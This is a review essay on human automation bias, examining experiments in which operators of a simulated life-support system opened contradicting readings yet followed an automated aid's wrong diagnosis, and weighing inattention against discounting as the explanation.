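# Commission errors made after inspecting contradicting information

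## What commission errors are, and what it means to inspect the data

A commission error occurs when someone follows an automated aid's wrong recommendation. Pilots, control-room operators and doctors use aids that detect problems, identify their causes or recommend what to do about them. Many people who make a commission error never check the recommendation, but others look at the gauge, record or image that contradicts it and follow the recommendation anyway.

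Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded three cases of this. They asked engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their limits until a valve or sensor developed a fault. Then an alarm came on and an automated aid displayed a diagnosis. If the student confirmed it, the aid carried out the repair. Students who wanted to test the diagnosis first could click on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph to see its reading for ten seconds. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and told them to check its diagnoses.

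After at least five correct diagnoses in a row, the aid displayed a wrong one. Three students clicked on the nitrogen flow, which was far below its standard level and so contradicted the diagnosis, but they still confirmed it. The experimenters then stopped the simulation and asked them what they had seen. All three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right.

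### The basic terms

Automation bias is the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka's term for the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research programme for NASA, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In one of her experiments, students did a flight-like computer task with six events that needed a response but that the aid did not flag. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18.

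Commission errors are harder to measure against a baseline, because people can't wrongly follow an aid they don't have. The closest substitute is to give the same problem to people working without the aid. Manzey's group did this in an earlier experiment with the capsule, where 13 of 14 unaided students correctly identified the fault that the aid misdiagnosed for everyone else. So the fault was not especially hard to find.

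Raw data are the readings, images or records from which a person could judge the recommendation independently. They can also include physical sensations. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied pilots who followed wrong advice about ice on the aircraft although the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Raw data can be wrong too, because sensors can fail, and a defective sensor is one of the faults in the capsule simulation. Skitka avoided this problem by telling her participants that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not, so distrust of a gauge could not justify following the aid instead.

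Verification means consulting the raw data to test a recommendation before acting on it. Complete verification means opening every item needed to show unambiguously whether the recommendation is right. The first failure is the first wrong output a user encounters from an aid that has so far been right. Experimenters often set this up by having the aid give many correct outputs before a wrong one.

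Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) named two sources of commission errors. People may make them by "not seeking out confirmatory or disconfirmatory information", or by discounting other information when a computer has already supplied a cue. Skitka calls the first a "short-circuited analysis" and regards it as a lapse of vigilance much like the one behind omission errors. Discounting would instead be a failure of judgement, in which a person takes in the contradicting information but gives it too little weight against the recommendation.

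The three students with the nitrogen flow do not fit either description well. They did seek out the information, and it is hard to see how they could have discounted a contradiction when, moments later, they said there was none.

### From opening a reading to acting on it

Part of the trouble is that "inspecting the data" covers several things a person can do or fail to do. In the nitrogen case, they would be as follows.

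1. The student opens the reading, by clicking on the flow meter.
2. The student fixates it, meaning that the eyes come to rest on the number.
3. The student reads it correctly, and so takes in that the flow is far below standard.
4. The student understands it as contradicting the aid. This takes knowledge of the system, because a person could register a low flow perfectly well without realising that the diagnosis on the screen requires a normal one.
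5. The student gives the contradiction enough weight to reject the diagnosis.

The two original explanations of commission errors are failing to seek information, where a person doesn't open the reading, and discounting, where they open it but don't give it weight. Manzey and colleagues proposed looking-but-not-seeing for cases between these two, in which a person opens or fixates information without processing it enough to notice its content. Even this category may be too coarse. In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) distinguish six senses in which someone might fail to see a thing in plain view, and argue that experiments can tell them apart.

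### What each kind of record can establish

Researchers cannot observe all five steps directly, and much of the disagreement about commission errors comes from treating a record of one step as evidence about another.

A log of mouse clicks shows that a person opened an item, and when, but only if the display hides the readings until someone asks for them. Manzey and colleagues based their verification score on such a log. They first used a task analysis to determine which readings a person needs to test each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, those of medium complexity three or four, and the most complex two readings plus two interventions in the system, whose effects separate one possible fault from another. The researchers then counted how many of these items each student opened or performed between the alarm and the first repair order. A student who covered them all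 had verified the diagnosis completely by this measure. But a click log doesn't show where the student looked during the ten seconds the number was on the screen, or whether the student took it in.

The same log also records how long a person spent on each reading, but this is at best a rough measure of thought. A well-trained student may need only a glance to take in one number. A student who has already noticed something odd will probably spend longer on the reading because of it, so the extra time would be a result of noticing rather than its cause.

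An eye tracker records fixations, meaning which items the eyes rested on and for how long. It is most useful when everything stays in view, because a click log then has nothing to record. Skitka's flight task, for example, kept four gauges permanently on the screen. She scored only the participants' responses, and acknowledged that these left open whether people had failed to check the gauges or had checked and discounted them. An eye tracker could have shown whether they looked at a gauge, but not whether they read it correctly, because people can look at a number while thinking about something else.

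Recall questions also test whether participants took in the information they looked at. In the capsule experiment, a questionnaire given immediately after the decision asked students which diagnosis the aid had displayed, which readings they had sampled, and how the critical readings related to one another. A student who reports the contradicting value correctly must have read it correctly, barring a lucky guess. It is less certain that the student also understood what the value implied for the diagnosis, although the question about relations comes close to testing that.

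Wrong answers are much harder to interpret. The student may never have processed the number, may have misread it, or may have read it correctly and forgotten it within seconds. Memory may also have filled the gap with "standard", the value that fitted the diagnosis the student had just confirmed. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, 4 could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. They had presumably used the information well enough to reach the right answer, so failing to recall a reading does not prove that a student failed to process it.

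The decision shows only whether the person followed the aid. Someone who confirms a wrong diagnosis could have failed at any of the five steps, and someone who rejects it may not have inspected anything, because general distrust of the aid would produce the same response.

By combining the click log, the recall questions and the students' decisions, Manzey and colleagues sorted commission errors into three groups: incomplete verification, complete verification without awareness of what the readings showed, and discounting, where a student opened every item, could report the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. This is more informative than counting wrong decisions, but the groups are imprecise. The group "without awareness" includes every student who opened all the items and then gave a wrong answer, whether the cause was inattention, misreading or forgetting. A student who skipped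 one item is placed under incomplete verification, even if that student also failed to take in the items that were open.

### Attention and the eyes

Psychologists separate overt from covert attention. Overt attention is where the eyes point or, on a display that hides its readings, which data a person opens. Covert attention is the mental processing given to something. The two normally go together, so a person's gaze is usually a decent guide to what they are thinking about. But people can also look at something without taking it in, as when they reach the foot of a page with no idea what was on it. Click logs and eye trackers record overt attention. Researchers have to infer covert attention from how long a person takes, what the person can report afterwards, or what the person does next. This matters for commission errors because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman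 and Manzey, 2010), a review of the field, gives attention a central role in explaining them, and the attention in question in the nitrogen case is covert, which nobody can record directly.

The best-known demonstration that people can look at something without noticing it is inattentional blindness, Mack and Rock's term for the failure to notice something unexpected in plain view while concentrating on something else. In the usual experiment, people count basketball passes or judge the lengths of lines, and miss an object that moves through the display. It also happens outside the laboratory. *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop* (Simons and Schlosser, 2017) found that about 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard of a car they had stopped, a result also described in the review *Inattentional blindness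 in medicine* (2024). The review adds that radiologists can easily miss a guidewire left inside a patient when their attention is elsewhere, even though it is obvious when they are searching for one.

How far this applies to reading a gauge is less clear than the phrase "looking but not seeing" suggests. Simons and Schlosser note that in most of these studies the missed object is unrelated to the task and unimportant to the participant, whereas a student who clicks on the nitrogen flow has asked for that number to test a diagnosis. The review *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* (2021) describes a somewhat closer experiment by Pammer and colleagues. People saw photographs of roads for a second and a half each and judged whether they were safe to drive on. One in ten did not report a child running toward the road, and over half did not see an adult or a child standing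 close by it. People can therefore miss something even when it is relevant to their task. Still, the photographs were shown briefly, and the figure by the road was an extra object that people had not been told to expect. The nitrogen reading was where the students expected it to be, and only its value was surprising.

### The question this raises

The obvious explanation for commission errors is that people do not look at the data. The earlier capsule experiments by Manzey's group gave this good support, since most participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had not fully checked it. But if some people open all the data and still err, then those who skipped the crucial reading might have erred even after opening it, and it is unclear whether failing to look was ever the cause.

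There are three main rival explanations for why operators follow an aid after opening data that contradict it. The first is that they looked without attending, and opening the data had become a routine. On this view, skipping the data is a more visible form of the same inattention. The second is that they saw the contradiction but discounted it. In that case they weighed the aid against the evidence badly, and more looking would not have helped. The third is that they checked the aid about as much as its reliability warranted. Complacency means checking automation less than a stated standard requires, so researchers would then have to defend the standard before calling these operators complacent.

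## The experiments in which operators checked everything and still followed the aid

The best evidence that people can check everything and still follow a wrong aid comes from one laboratory, at the Berlin Institute of Technology, and one computer simulation, AutoCAMS. This is the simulated space capsule in which three students misreported the nitrogen flow. The psychologist Robert Hockey and his colleagues wrote the original program to study how stress affects complex work, and the Berlin group used modified versions to study automated aids. Manzey and colleagues ran two experiments with it for their 2012 paper. One compared three versions of the aid, and the other asked students what they remembered of the readings they had opened.

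### What a student in the capsule has to do

In the 2012 version the life-support system can develop nine faults, all in its oxygen or nitrogen subsystem. For example, a valve can block, leak or stick open, or a sensor can fail. A typical fault goes like this:

1. A master alarm turns red and a clock starts counting the seconds since the fault began. The aid displays its diagnosis.
2. The student can test the diagnosis by opening readings, each of which disappears after ten seconds until the student clicks on it again.
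3. The student orders a repair. With the simpler versions of the aid this means choosing an order from a menu, and with the most automated version it means confirming the diagnosis.
4. The repair takes 60 seconds. Meanwhile the student has to keep the broken subsystem within its limits by hand, unless the aid is the most automated version, which does this too.
5. If the diagnosis was right, the alarm turns green. If it was wrong, the alarm stays red and the student has to go on controlling the subsystem by hand until a correct repair is complete.

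As side tasks, the student has to record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and click a "communication link" icon as fast as possible whenever it appears, about twice a minute. So the student always has something else to get back to, although a wrong repair wastes far more time than a careful check takes.

The ten-second limit makes checking a little harder. Some faults have similar symptoms, and the student can only tell them apart by comparing two readings. A student who takes too long to reach the second reading has to compare it with the first from memory or click on the first one again.

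The students knew the system well by the time the aid failed. *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes the training for the recall experiment. On the first day, the students spent about four hours learning to identify and repair seven faults without any aid. On the second day they took a 45-minute practical test, and only those who passed could continue. On the third day, the researchers introduced and explained the aid, let the students practise with it on faults it diagnosed correctly, and warned them to check its diagnoses. So it is unlikely that many students followed the wrong diagnosis because they didn't know how to check it or that they should.

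### What counts as checking everything

The verification score runs from zero, for a student who opened none of the required readings, to one, for a student who opened them all. This scoring follows a proposal by Moray and Inagaki, who researched how people monitor machines, to compare operators with a model of ideal information sampling.

The meaning of the score depends on which readings the researchers require. Manzey and colleagues separated relevant readings, which were useful for testing a diagnosis, from a smaller set of necessary ones, without which the student could not settle the matter. In the three-aid experiment, students opened fewer of the relevant readings as the session went on. This was mostly because they had learned which readings they could do without, rather than because they had grown careless, since they still opened 93.5% of the necessary ones on average, with no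 significant decline.

A student needs every necessary reading to confirm a diagnosis, because several faults can share a symptom, but may need only one to reject it, if that reading rules the diagnosis out. A student who skipped one item, and so counted as an incomplete checker, might therefore still have had a clear contradiction on the screen. Manzey and colleagues refer to students who missed the wrong diagnosis after opening "some or all" of the contradictory readings. If anything, then, the number of people who erred after a complete check underestimates how many opened a contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

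### The early experiments

In the Berlin group's first experiments, most of the errors came from people who hadn't checked properly, and only a minority of the participants who checked everything went on to err. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the 24 participants in one of these experiments, presumably five people, followed the wrong diagnosis.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found a far higher error rate in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They recruited 24 engineering students and dropped one who did not follow the instructions for detecting faults. All the students worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid diagnosed 11 correctly, failed to report two, and misdiagnosed the last, and 74% of the students followed that wrong diagnosis.

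This works out to 17 of the 23 students. Manzey and colleagues later gave the figure as 75%, which would be 18 of 24 and would include the student the researchers had dropped.

About 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped at least some of the readings that would have exposed it. Over the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, the students who later followed the wrong diagnosis opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who later caught the error.

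The other 20% or so, which must be three or four students, had opened every reading they needed. Bahner and colleagues attributed these errors to a problem in decision making, but they had recorded only mouse clicks and the state of the subsystems, so they had no evidence about what those students had taken in.

### The three-aid experiment

Manzey and colleagues gave 42 engineering students one of three aids and had another 14 work without any. All three aids displayed the same diagnoses, but one left the student to plan and carry out the response, another listed the actions to take, and the third carried them out once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers expected students to check the more automated aids less carefully, and so follow more wrong diagnoses.

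The session had five 40-minute blocks, and the aid was available in the middle three. It correctly diagnosed six faults in each of those blocks, then misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block. The wrong diagnosis misled 6 of the 14 students whose aid only diagnosed, 7 of the 14 whose aid also listed actions, and 5 of the 14 whose aid did everything. Chance could easily produce differences this small, so there is no sign that more automation led to more errors.

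Altogether, 18 of 42 aided students (43%) misdiagnosed the fault, compared with 1 of the 14 who worked without an aid (7%; Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02). The unaided students had the same training and could open the same readings, so the wrong diagnosis itself seems to have misled the aided students.

So far the result resembles the earlier ones, but 11 of the 18 students had opened every necessary reading, and the other seven had missed at least one. The students who erred and those who caught the error did not differ significantly in the share of necessary readings they opened, whereas in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues the two groups had differed clearly in how much they checked.

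### Time spent on each reading

Students who followed the wrong diagnosis spent significantly less time per reading than students who rejected it.

To find out whether the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis were simply faster workers, the researchers compared the two groups on the three earlier blocks, in which the aid had been right. There, both groups had spent about the same time on each reading. When the wrong diagnosis appeared, the students who went on to reject it slowed down, while those who accepted it kept their usual pace.

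This is the most suggestive result in the experiment, but the comparison is between everyone who erred and everyone who didn't. The 18 students who erred include the seven who had skipped something, and Manzey and colleagues do not report times for the 11 complete checkers separately. It is possible that those 11 slowed down a bit and the other seven did not. It is also possible that all 18 behaved alike. (The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests imply that one of the 42 students is missing from this analysis, though one student is unlikely to matter much.)

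It's also unclear exactly what "time per reading" measures. The researchers define verification time as the time from the alarm to the first repair order. If they divided this by the number of readings, as seems likely, the result includes any time a student spent hesitating or thinking after the last number had disappeared. A longer time per reading would then show that a student took longer to decide, but not necessarily that they looked at the numbers for longer.

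Manzey and colleagues took the unchanged pace as a sign that the students were checking only superficially. They thought it unlikely that the students had misunderstood the readings, since the training had been thorough and the readings unambiguously contradicted the diagnosis. But they wrote that the data were not fully conclusive, which was one reason they ran the recall experiment.

### The recall experiment

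This experiment had 88 students, all using the most automated aid. For half of them, the aid gave five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and for the other half it gave 20. Some students in each half also received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The researchers told everyone to expect five 30-minute blocks, so that nobody could guess when the session would really end.

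Only 11 of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 9 of these were among the 44 who had not seen a wrong diagnosis before. Errors were not more common after a longer run of correct diagnoses, with 6 among the 44 students who had just seen five and 5 among the 44 who had just seen 20. This went somewhat against the researchers' hypothesis that trust would build up over a long run and checking would fall off.

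The 11 errors break down as follows:

- Six students had not opened everything they needed.
- Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of them gave the wrong value for the nitrogen flow. The fourth could not recall how two critical readings related to each other, although the log showed that he had looked at both.
- One had opened everything, knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and followed it anyway. He could not give a clear reason.

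Of the five students who checked completely and erred, four failed the recall questions, compared with 4 of the 77 (about 5%) who rejected the wrong diagnosis. Despite the small numbers, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.0002). The reason for it is much less clear, because a student who has just caught the aid in an error has a good reason to remember the number that revealed it.

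The last student on the list is the only clear case of discounting in any of these experiments. He gave no reasons, but that means little, since people often can't explain a decision they have just discovered to be a mistake.

### The nitrogen flow

The nitrogen case is easier to follow with a concrete pair of faults. Neither account of the experiment names the faults, so the example here is invented to fit what the researchers report.

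Suppose the reading for cabin pressure starts to fall. Either the pressure sensor is defective and the actual pressure is fine, or a nitrogen valve is blocked and the pressure really is falling because too little nitrogen is getting through. The pressure reading looks the same in both cases, but the operator can distinguish them by checking the nitrogen flow, which is at its standard rate if the sensor is at fault and well below it if the valve is.

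The aid displays "defective sensor". A student who checks the flow meter sees a flow far below standard, which rules out that diagnosis and, for a student who knows the system, points to the right one. In the experiment, three students opened a low reading like this and then reported it as standard.

In the earlier three-aid experiment, students with this kind of aid took an average of 21 seconds from the alarm to the repair order while the aid was working properly. If the students here worked at a similar speed, they had seen the number less than half a minute before the program stopped and had little time to forget it, though they then had other questions to answer.

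All three made the same mistake, which fit the aid's diagnosis. We would expect this if the diagnosis had shaped what they took in or remembered. But "standard" is also the obvious answer for someone who doesn't remember the number, since it is the normal value.

### How much the counts can bear

All these shares come from very small groups. The table below gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of commission errors that followed a complete check. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

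| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened everything necessary | 95% interval for that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 (74%) | 3 or 4 of 17 (about 20%) | 6–41% if 3, 10–47% if 4 |
| Manzey and colleagues, three aids | 18 of 42 (43%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 39–80% |
| Manzey and colleagues, recall | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 5 of 11 (45%) | 21–72% |

Both 2012 experiments are consistent with anywhere from about 40% to about 70% of commission errors in this task following a complete check, so they don't establish whether most errors do or only a minority. The finer breakdown in the recall experiment is even less certain. Of the 11 students who erred, four could not report what they had opened (interval 15 to 65%) and one knowingly went against the readings (interval 2 to 38%).

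The lower figure from Bahner and colleagues could reflect a real difference. Fisher's test comparing their result with the three-aid experiment gives a p-value of about 0.02 if three of their students had checked everything, or about 0.04 if four had. The most likely reason for the difference is that their students checked much less overall. The share of errors that follow a complete check depends on how many people check everything, so it has to be low when hardly anyone does, and it can be high even if a complete check protects people quite well.

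Eleven of the 18 errors came after a complete check, but this doesn't show that complete checking is useless. To judge that, we would need the share of complete checks that ended in an error. Nobody can calculate that share exactly from the published figures, because Manzey and colleagues don't say how many of the students who rejected the diagnosis had checked completely.

The results still set a minimum for the risk of error after a complete check. In the three-aid experiment, 11 students checked everything and still followed the wrong diagnosis, while 24 aided students rejected it. If all 24 had also checked everything, 11 of 35 complete checkers erred, or 31%. If some of the 24 had skipped something, the risk was higher. The same calculation for the recall experiment gives 5 of 82, or at least 6%. A complete check therefore left a considerable risk of error in one experiment and perhaps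 a rather small one in the other, although the students were similar and the tasks very similar.

In the recall experiment, half the students had already seen a wrong diagnosis, which probably explains some of the gap. It can't easily explain all of it, because only 9 of the 44 students seeing their first wrong diagnosis followed it, about half the rate in the three-aid experiment.

In a later experiment from the same laboratory, incomplete checking again looks like much the better explanation. Sixteen rested students did a version of the task in which they met their first wrong diagnosis. The seven who followed it had opened only 61.5% of the necessary readings on average, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them.

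### How many separate experiments there are

The 2010 paper by Reichenbach and colleagues and the 2012 recall experiment report the same data, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. Both report 88 engineering students, 65 of them men, and the same 11 errors with the same breakdown.

There may be a similar overlap for the three-aid experiment. Reichenbach and colleagues trace the idea of looking-but-not-seeing to a 2008 conference paper by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch. Its title refers to the effects of "function allocation", meaning how work is divided between the aid and the person. The three-aid experiment varied this division, and the 2012 paper credits that experiment with the same idea. The 2008 and 2012 papers probably describe the same students.

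Reichenbach and colleagues write that in the group's studies up to 2008, up to 50% of the participants who erred had opened everything they needed, but in the three-aid experiment 61% had. Perhaps the 2008 paper counted complete checks differently or left some students out, or perhaps it reports a different experiment. Until someone settles this, the cautious course is to treat the 2008 paper as a report of the three-aid experiment.

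By that count, two independent experiments provide most of the evidence that people err after checking everything, and only one of them asked people what they had seen. Bahner and colleagues add three or four cases, about which little is known beyond what the operators clicked. The total is 19 or 20 people.

Nobody outside the Berlin group seems to have published a replication that logs each reading, scores the checks against a task analysis and then asks people what the readings were. Such a study would not be difficult to run, but it would need to be large. Each participant can experience an aid's first failure only once, so at an error rate like the one in the recall experiment, collecting 50 commission errors would take about 400 trained participants.

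## The view that operators look without paying attention

The best-known explanation of these errors comes from Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. Their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brought together two mostly separate lines of research. Researchers on complacency had studied people who monitor an automated system while doing other work and sometimes miss its failures. Researchers on automation bias had studied people who get advice from an aid. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention, and they argued that automation bias depends on similar processes. If so, many commission errors happen because the operator never weighs the contradicting evidence.

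On this view, a student who clicks on the nitrogen flow without taking in the number has failed in much the same way as a student who never clicks on it, because both have withdrawn attention from the reading, covertly in the first case and overtly in the second. This fits the students who opened a low reading and then reported a normal one. It also fits a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their autopilot's mode and still got the mode wrong.

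### Three sources of error

Manzey and colleagues included this idea in the classification they used in the recall experiment, which had three categories: incomplete checks, complete but inattentive checks, and discounting. They added the second category, while the other two were already in the literature.

Two of the three sources of error are failures of attention, and they accounted for 10 of the 11 errors in the recall experiment. Manzey and colleagues concluded that withdrawn attention could explain the "vast majority" of commission errors.

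The classification matters because the remedies differ. If operators skip readings, a designer can put the readings in front of them or require a check before the aid acts. But a required check may just add clicks when operators open the readings without processing them.

### The integrated model

Parasuraman and Manzey also proposed a model of how an operator gets into this state. In their model, complacency potential is a tendency to deal with a particular system less attentively. It depends on the person (for example, their general attitude to technology), the situation (for example, how much other work they have) and the automation (for example, how reliable it has been). An operator with this tendency samples less information or processes it less thoroughly. This does no visible harm while the automation is right, but when the automation fails, the operator may miss a problem it didn't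 report (an omission error) or follow its wrong advice (a commission error).

Two feedback loops then change the tendency over time.

- In the positive loop, the aid keeps giving good advice, so the operator trusts it more and checks it less. Because nothing goes wrong, the lighter checking seems justified and the operator checks less still. Manzey and colleagues compare this to "learned carelessness", a term from earlier work on how people come to neglect precautions.
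- In the negative loop, the operator sees the automation fail, trusts it less and goes back to checking. Manzey and colleagues expected this loop to be much the stronger of the two.

Parasuraman and Manzey offered their model as an account of complacency and of only some automation bias, which allows for people who see a contradiction and discount it. Two years later, Manzey and colleagues described the same model as covering "at least most kinds" of automation bias. This stronger claim depends heavily on the 11 errors in the recall experiment.

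The recall experiment also tested the loops, and it supported the negative one much better. Among the students who saw a wrong diagnosis at the start and then worked through all four blocks, the failure lowered trust sharply, and trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But their checking hardly relaxed. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure, and the gap lasted the whole session.

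The positive loop appeared in students' reported trust in the aid but not in their behaviour. Students who had not seen the aid fail trusted it more and more over the first three blocks, yet the share of necessary readings they opened did not fall significantly, and their errors did not become more common. Of the students meeting their first wrong diagnosis, 6 of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after twenty. These numbers are too small to show that a long run of correct diagnoses protects people, but a self-reinforcing process should produce more errors after the longer run. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real workplaces such effects develop over months or years, so a session of a couple of hours may be too short to show them.

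The three-aid experiment offers better evidence that people withdraw attention when checking takes more effort. Students opened 97.6% of the information they needed for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch the effect. Students with the most automated aid skipped these interventions more than the others did, though most still opened the readings. They also became better at remembering the carbon dioxide log as soon as the aid arrived, as we would expect if they had shifted attention to other tasks. But that aid did the repairs for them, which gave them more spare time anyway, and they followed the wrong diagnosis no more often than the other groups did.

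### The argument for looking-but-not-seeing

None of this shows that people who opened every reading were inattentive. Manzey and colleagues argue for that by elimination.

1. The readings contradicted the diagnosis unequivocally, so ambiguous data cannot explain the errors.
2. The students had thorough training, so they would have understood the readings if they had taken them in.
3. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no more time per reading than they had when the aid was right, so they showed no sign of noticing anything odd.
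4. Of the five students in the recall experiment who checked everything and still erred, four could not correctly report what they had seen.

If the data were clear, the students were competent, and they neither hesitated nor remembered the data, inattention is the natural remaining explanation. This argument is sensible, but most of its steps are weaker than they look.

In the three-aid experiment, the students had passed a test of their knowledge but still misdiagnosed faults when they had no aid. The four groups misdiagnosed between 13% and 19% of the faults in the first block, when everyone worked without an aid, and the group that never received one misdiagnosed about 9% in the next three blocks. Some errors on this task therefore have nothing to do with automation.

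Ordinary mistakes cannot explain why 43% of aided students got the critical fault wrong, since only one of the 14 unaided students did. But in the recall experiment, only 5 of 88 students erred after a complete check. Five students in a group that size might well have misdiagnosed the fault without the aid, and the experiment had no unaided group to rule this out. Misunderstanding does not explain the errors of the three students who got the value of the nitrogen flow wrong, but it could explain the error of the fourth, who could not say how two of the readings were related.

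### What reading time can show

Only the students who caught the error slowed down when the aid was wrong. Manzey and colleagues explain this by saying that these students "became aware of the incongruity" and so spent longer evaluating the data.

That explanation is very plausible, but it makes the extra time a result of noticing the contradiction. The other students' steady pace then shows only that they did not react to it, which we already knew from their decision. It cannot show why they missed it. Manzey and colleagues also cite a finding by Schriver and colleagues (2008) that pilots who gave more attention to the cues relevant to a failure made more accurate decisions. This finding has the same problem, since pilots may well look longer at a cue because they have recognised what it means.

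A student who keeps a steady pace may still have noticed the contradiction and discounted it. One of the faults in the capsule is a defective sensor, so a student who trusts the aid could see a strange number, assume the instrument is faulty and move on within a second or two. People slow down when a contradiction troubles them, but some may decide very quickly that it doesn't matter.

If inattention came first, we would expect signs of it before the contradiction appeared. But during the earlier faults, the two groups spent about the same time on each reading, which is some evidence against the idea that the students who erred had been checking more superficially for some time.

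The idea could still be right if nearly everyone was checking superficially by then and only some students happened to notice the low reading. Similarly, in experiments on inattentional blindness, people do the same task under the same conditions and only some of them spot the unexpected object. But then the amount of attention students had been paying would not explain why some erred and others didn't. The difference would have to come from something else, such as chance or how well each student remembered what a normal flow looks like.

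### What recall can show

The recall evidence is stronger because it bears on what the students took in. Its main weakness is that the experimenters asked the questions after the students had decided. By then, students who had caught the error had more reason to remember the number, and students who had missed it had just confirmed a diagnosis that implied a normal value.

Students who misreported what they had seen may have been justifying their decisions in hindsight. They were not necessarily lying, because people can come to remember readings that fit what they have decided. Pilots in another experiment, for example, reported seeing signs that confirmed their decisions but had never appeared.

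The questionnaire may have encouraged this. If the students answered its questions in the order Manzey and colleagues list them, they named the aid's diagnosis just before they described the data, so the expected values would have been fresh in their minds.

Manzey and colleagues put their questions only after the critical wrong diagnosis. A fairer test would be to stop the simulation after a *correct* diagnosis and ask the same questions. The students would then have no surprising number to remember and no mistake to justify, so their answers would show how much they normally take in when they check a diagnosis. If many of them could not report readings they had opened half a minute before, that would be good evidence that routine checks are often inattentive. The test would use up participants quickly, because students who had answered the questions once would probably read the numbers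 more carefully afterwards.

The timing and recall results also support each other less than they seem to, because a student who misses a contradiction for any reason will neither slow down nor remember it. Both results indicate that most of these students did not register the contradiction, but neither gives much evidence of the cause.

### Looking at a display while doing something else

People who monitor an automated display while steering by hand normally have to look away from one to see the other, so they might miss malfunctions only because they are looking elsewhere. In *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation*, Duley, Westerman and colleagues (1997) tested this by placing the automated display on top of the steering task. The participants' eyes now fell on the display as they steered, but they still detected its malfunctions poorly.

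This evidence is valuable because it depends on neither reading time nor memory. It suggests that people can miss automated information right in front of them, even when they are supposed to be monitoring it. Manzey and colleagues cite it as an effect similar to their own.

The experiment by Duley and colleagues differs from the nitrogen flow case. It measured missed malfunctions, which are closer to omission errors, and none of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis after checking it. They were also busy steering, and the gauges happened to lie where they were looking, whereas a student who clicks on a flow meter has interrupted other work to ask for one particular number. People are presumably better at taking in a number they have just asked for than a display in view during another task, though it is hard to say by how much.

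### Could the view turn out to be wrong?

A more basic worry is that "attention" may cover so much that no result could count against the view. In the recall experiment, students counted as having withdrawn attention if they skipped a reading, or if they opened every reading but could not report what one showed. An error counted as discounting only if the student opened every reading, remembered the contradiction and was willing to admit it. A student who saw the low flow, dismissed it and then misremembered it would be classified as inattentive. So the finding that 10 of 11 errors were attentional results partly from this classification.

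The word "inattention" also blurs some differences that matter. A student whose mind has wandered to the carbon dioxide log may barely process the flow reading, while another may look straight at the number and misread it because they expect it to be normal. Both failures could be called inattention, but asking people to concentrate would probably help the first student more than the second. If any failure to take in a reading counts as inattention, then saying that someone erred because they weren't attending explains little more than saying that they erred because they didn't take in the reading.

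The view becomes testable when it includes a claim about attention that doesn't depend on the error itself, as the feedback loops do. The recall experiment supported the negative loop, but it found no significant effect of a long good run on errors or on how many of the necessary readings students opened. A separate measure of how hard people are thinking while they read would also help. The capsule program already records one candidate, the time a student takes to click on the communication link. Someone absorbed in a puzzling reading should respond more slowly than usual, while someone checking without paying attention should respond at normal speed. Manzey and colleagues found no significant differences in these times across the types of aid, but they did not compare the students who erred with those who didn't. The icon appears only about twice a minute, so a single fault would yield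 at most one response per student, and a useful test would need more frequent prompts.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Parasuraman and Manzey claim more broadly that omission and commission errors share an attentional cause. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the automation failures that correspond to these two errors. Participants ran a process-control simulation with an aid that helped them diagnose problems. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, so that participants came to depend on it, and then failed without warning. It gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

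Earlier studies had compared wrong advice with missing advice, but their participants had not been equally prepared for the two kinds of error. Wickens and colleagues removed that difference by making each kind of error a surprise first failure.

While the aid worked, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Wrong advice and missing advice each undid some of these benefits. Wrong advice reduced accuracy far more than missing advice did, and missing advice also slowed diagnosis. Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and the effect of missing advice to complacency, and conclude that wrong advice is more problematic.

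The same level of inattention could explain both results, even though the two failures had such different effects. Suppose all the operators had stopped following the raw data closely by the time the aid failed. Those whose aid went silent would realize at once that they had to make the diagnosis themselves, and would be slow because they were starting from scratch. Those given wrong advice would already have an answer on the screen, and so would have no reason to start their own diagnosis.

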